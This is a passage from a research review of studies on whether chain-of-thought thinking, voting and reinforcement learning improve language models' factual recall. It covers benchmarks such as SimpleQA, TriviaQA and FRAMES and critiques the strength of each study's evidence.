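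GPT-OSS-20B allows a closer comparison because the same model ran at two levels of effort. It made up fewer answers at medium effort, which seems to contradict the rise in wrong answers that Zhao and colleagues measured. But at medium effort it often reached its token limit before answering, and the table counts only finished replies. For "where" questions about terms, it finished 24.5% of its replies. If it had finished the rest, its rate of made-up answers could have been anywhere from 11% to 86%, which is too wide a range to compare with low effort. For "what does it mean" questions, it finished 80%, which puts the rate between 33% and 53%. Even 53% is slightly below the 55% at low effort, so the model did improve on that question.

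The models that most often refused to describe invented things also tended to refuse more questions about real ones. In a hand check of 64 refusals, 17% still contained a false claim about something related. For example, Qwen3 said it knew of no such train crash, then described a Delta plane grounded by a derailment near the airport in Atlanta.

Invented things may also be a fair stand-in for obscure ones. Across models and types of question, a model's refusal rate on invented things correlated at 0.78 with its rate on rare real things, but only at 0.31 with its rate on common ones. Recall-then-reason can help least in this case, since the model may write down "facts" about something that was not in its training data.

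### Thinking against none, more against some, many attempts against one

Much of the apparent conflict over whether thinking helps recall comes from mixing up different comparisons. Zhao and colleagues tested three of these comparisons and got a different result for each.

Some thinking is usually better than none. The table compares six models on SimpleQA with thinking off (or at GPT-5's minimal setting, which produced no thinking tokens) and with thinking that averaged between about 190 and 620 tokens. The last column, calculated from the others, is accuracy on the questions the model attempted.

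| Model | Right, % | Wrong, % | Right when attempted, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 45 → 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 15 → 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 30 → 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 38 → 36 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 5 → 10 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 8 → 9 |

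GPT-5 clearly recalled more, since it gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly doubled its accuracy, mainly by attempting 71% of the questions instead of 42%. About 30% of its attempts were right both times, but the newly attempted questions were probably harder, so its recall may have improved somewhat too. The Qwen3 models gained no right answers, presumably because they are small and had stored few of these facts, but they learned to refuse questions. On FRAMES, where each question needs several facts, all six models improved, and GPT-5 went from 14.6% to 64.9%.

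Increasing the amount of thinking, unlike introducing it, brought little or no improvement. GPT-5's score on SimpleQA, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, stayed near 52% while its thinking grew tenfold. Recalling a stored fact probably takes only a short trace, and once the relevant facts are in it, further text mostly repeats or embellishes them. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the benefit of filler also peaked.

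Gekhman and colleagues' gains at large k show what a model can reach in many attempts, but not which answer a user gets. Zhao and colleagues had models answer each question 15 times and chose the final answer by vote. o3-mini's accuracy didn't change, GPT-5 mini gained about 1 point on SimpleQA and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4. But wrong answers fell in all five models they tested, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

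Most of that drop came from refusals. When voting removed one of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers on SimpleQA, the replacement was a refusal 73.9% of the time. This is probably because wrong answers split the vote, while refusals all count as the same answer. If five of 15 samples are "I don't know" and the other ten each give a different name, the final answer is "I don't know". Voting is therefore a decent way to avoid errors, at 15 times the compute, but a poor way to recall more.

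### Rewarding correct answers

Since longer thinking doesn't help much, Ma and Hewitt asked whether models could learn to think better about facts. They first tested two prompts, one that added "think step-by-step" to the question and one that forced the model to leave its thinking empty. The table gives the percentage of TriviaQA questions answered correctly.

| Model | Thinking forced empty | Default | With "think step-by-step" |
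| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2 | 60.1 | 61.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4 | 55.1 | 56.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | not tested | 90.8 | 91.5 |

Averaged over TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the phrase raised scores by 0.8 points and empty thinking lowered them by 6.9. The drop from empty thinking ranged from under 1 point for the smallest model to 15 for GPT-OSS-20B. A model trained always to think may also perform poorly with an empty thinking section for reasons unrelated to memory.

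Ma and Hewitt conclude that, by default, models don't think about facts as well as they could, because the phrase helped on facts but not on maths, where earlier training had already taught the models to reason. The evidence is thin. Only four of the eight gains on facts were statistically significant. The three open models lost 0.5 to 1.0 points on maths, but GPT-5.2 gained 1.2, slightly more than on either set of factual questions.

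They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning, in groups of eight answers. The reward looks only at the final answer:

r = r_answer + 0.1 · (f − 1)

Here r_answer is 1 if the answer matches the key exactly, 0.5 if it contains the right answer along with other words, and 0 otherwise. f is 1 if the answer has the required tags and 0 if not, so a missing tag lowers the reward by 0.1. The reward does not depend on what the model writes while thinking.

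For comparison, they also trained the model by ordinary supervised learning on 40,000 of its own traces that had led to right answers. This teaches the model to imitate its successes, but the model doesn't learn from its failures or from new attempts made as it improves. The table shows the percentage of right answers. Another model picked out a single answer from each reply, so a reply could not score by listing several guesses.

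| Question set | Before training | Supervised on correct traces | Rewarded for correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The gain on SimpleQA is not statistically significant, and supervised training did almost as well there. The gain on TriviaQA, 9.9 points, is more than twice the gain on any other set. Some of it may come from learning the style of TriviaQA's questions, and some from facts that appear in both its training and test questions, an overlap Ma and Hewitt don't report checking for. Counting only exact matches, accuracy on TriviaQA rose by 27 points, from 36.5% to 63.6%, but most of the gain beyond 9.9 points comes from answering in fewer words.

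Another baseline trained the model on the right answers alone, with a line of filler in place of thinking. It scored about 26% on TriviaQA, far below the 45.2% the model scored with empty thinking before this training, so the training probably damaged the model.

Ma and Hewitt read the trained model's traces and did not find the thinking consistently better. Traces grew from 94 to 107 tokens on average. Where training had corrected an answer, the model often just gave the right one earlier. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model wavered between Rabindranath Tagore and an "Abdul Hamid" and chose Hamid, while the trained model wrote "Answer: Rudyard Kipling" and stopped. Other traces were as muddled as before. Asked where the Manuel M. Torres Dam is, the trained model considered Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before correctly settling on Mexico. Ma and Hewitt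 argue that good thinking for recall is whatever helps the model produce the fact, whether or not a reader would find it sensible.

### Training recall with no thinking at all

If the visible thinking hardly improved, perhaps the training had made the facts easier to produce. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Reasoning* by rewarding three ordinary models for direct answers, with no chain of thought before or after training. They removed every test question about a fact that the training questions covered. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training.

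| Question set | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | OLMo 2, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

Training produced an average relative gain of about 27%, or 36% without SimpleQA. A majority vote over 32 answers from the untrained models helped only slightly, and chain-of-thought prompts helped unevenly and less than training did.

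The new answers seem to have been in the models already. Yang and colleagues sampled each untrained model 128 times on the questions it got wrong, and counted how often the right answer appeared. Training fixed about 52% of the questions on which it had appeared 9 to 16 times, and 6% to 13% of those on which it had never appeared. Even a fact that never appeared may still be stored, because an answer with a probability of 2.3% would be absent from all 128 samples 5% of the time. The pass@k results also suggest that the models already had the answers. One or two answers from a trained model were as likely to include a right one as 16 or 32 from an untrained model, but with 256 answers each, the two were nearly equal. Training therefore mostly turned unlikely right answers into the model's most likely ones, which voting and longer thinking had failed to do.

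Since the test questions covered different facts, the models must have learned something general. One possibility is that they learned what kind of answer is marked correct in a question set, such as how specific a place or date should be. That would fit the results on Natural Questions, where the gains were largest and where Roberts and colleagues had found the answer key unreliable. But training on one set also improved scores on the others, apart from SimpleQA. This suggests that the models learned more than the style of one answer key.

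Yang and colleagues trained models on equal-sized subsets of questions and found that the most useful were those the untrained model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts. These produced 83% of the full gain, compared with 31% for questions the model usually got right. Over many rounds of training, the model eventually answered some of the questions it had never got right, and the reward then made those correct answers more common.

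Training on SimpleQA probably failed because correct answers were too rare. Even if the model had a 4% chance of answering each question correctly, 72% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct one, and the model would learn nothing from them.

### Training a model to supply the missing facts

In a first stage they call priming, Ying and colleagues trained one model to write out extra facts as triples, which a second, fixed model used to answer the question. The reward was 0.6 if the fixed model's answer was an exact match, plus 0.4 times its word overlap with the right answer, with a penalty for malformed output. In the second stage, the trained model thought and answered by itself without writing triples, and its own answer was scored the same way.

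The table gives average accuracy in percent on the three multi-step sets used for training and on four other sets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and Bamboogle). All methods received the same retrieved triples.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, training sets | Qwen2.5-7B, other sets | Qwen3-8B, training sets | Qwen3-8B, other sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking, no extra training | 24.0 | 29.7 | 26.1 | 39.3 |
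| Recitation prompt, no extra training | 28.2 | 38.2 | 30.9 | 37.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 27.1 | 32.5 | 32.3 | 39.6 |
| Both of Ying and colleagues' stages | 33.1 | 38.9 | 34.5 | 41.4 |

The two stages together did best throughout, but part of their lead came from a weak baseline. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.9% on HotpotQA, less than before training, so the 11.5-point lead on that dataset is weak evidence for the method. With Qwen3-8B, where ordinary training worked, the lead on HotpotQA was 3.1 points. On datasets not used in training, a recitation prompt that requires no training brought Qwen2.5-7B to within 0.7 points of the full method.

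Ying and colleagues ran only one test without any retrieved text, on 2WikiMultihopQA. All versions wrote triples before answering.

| Training | Question only | With retrieved triples | With triples and documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.2 | 27.6 | 30.7 |
| Priming stage | 30.0 | 33.1 | 41.3 |
| Both stages | 30.1 | 36.2 | 46.6 |

On closed-book questions, the priming stage produced the whole gain of about 6 points. The second stage added 5 points when the prompt included documents, so it seems mainly to have taught the model to use the text it was given.

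They also tested whether priming had made stored facts easier to reach. They took correct triples that the trained 7-billion-parameter model had written, hid the last item and asked several models to fill it in. The trained model filled in 35.2% correctly, while untrained models with up to 72 billion parameters got less than 27%. But the trained model had an advantage because it had written those triples. A fairer test would use facts that none of the models had chosen.
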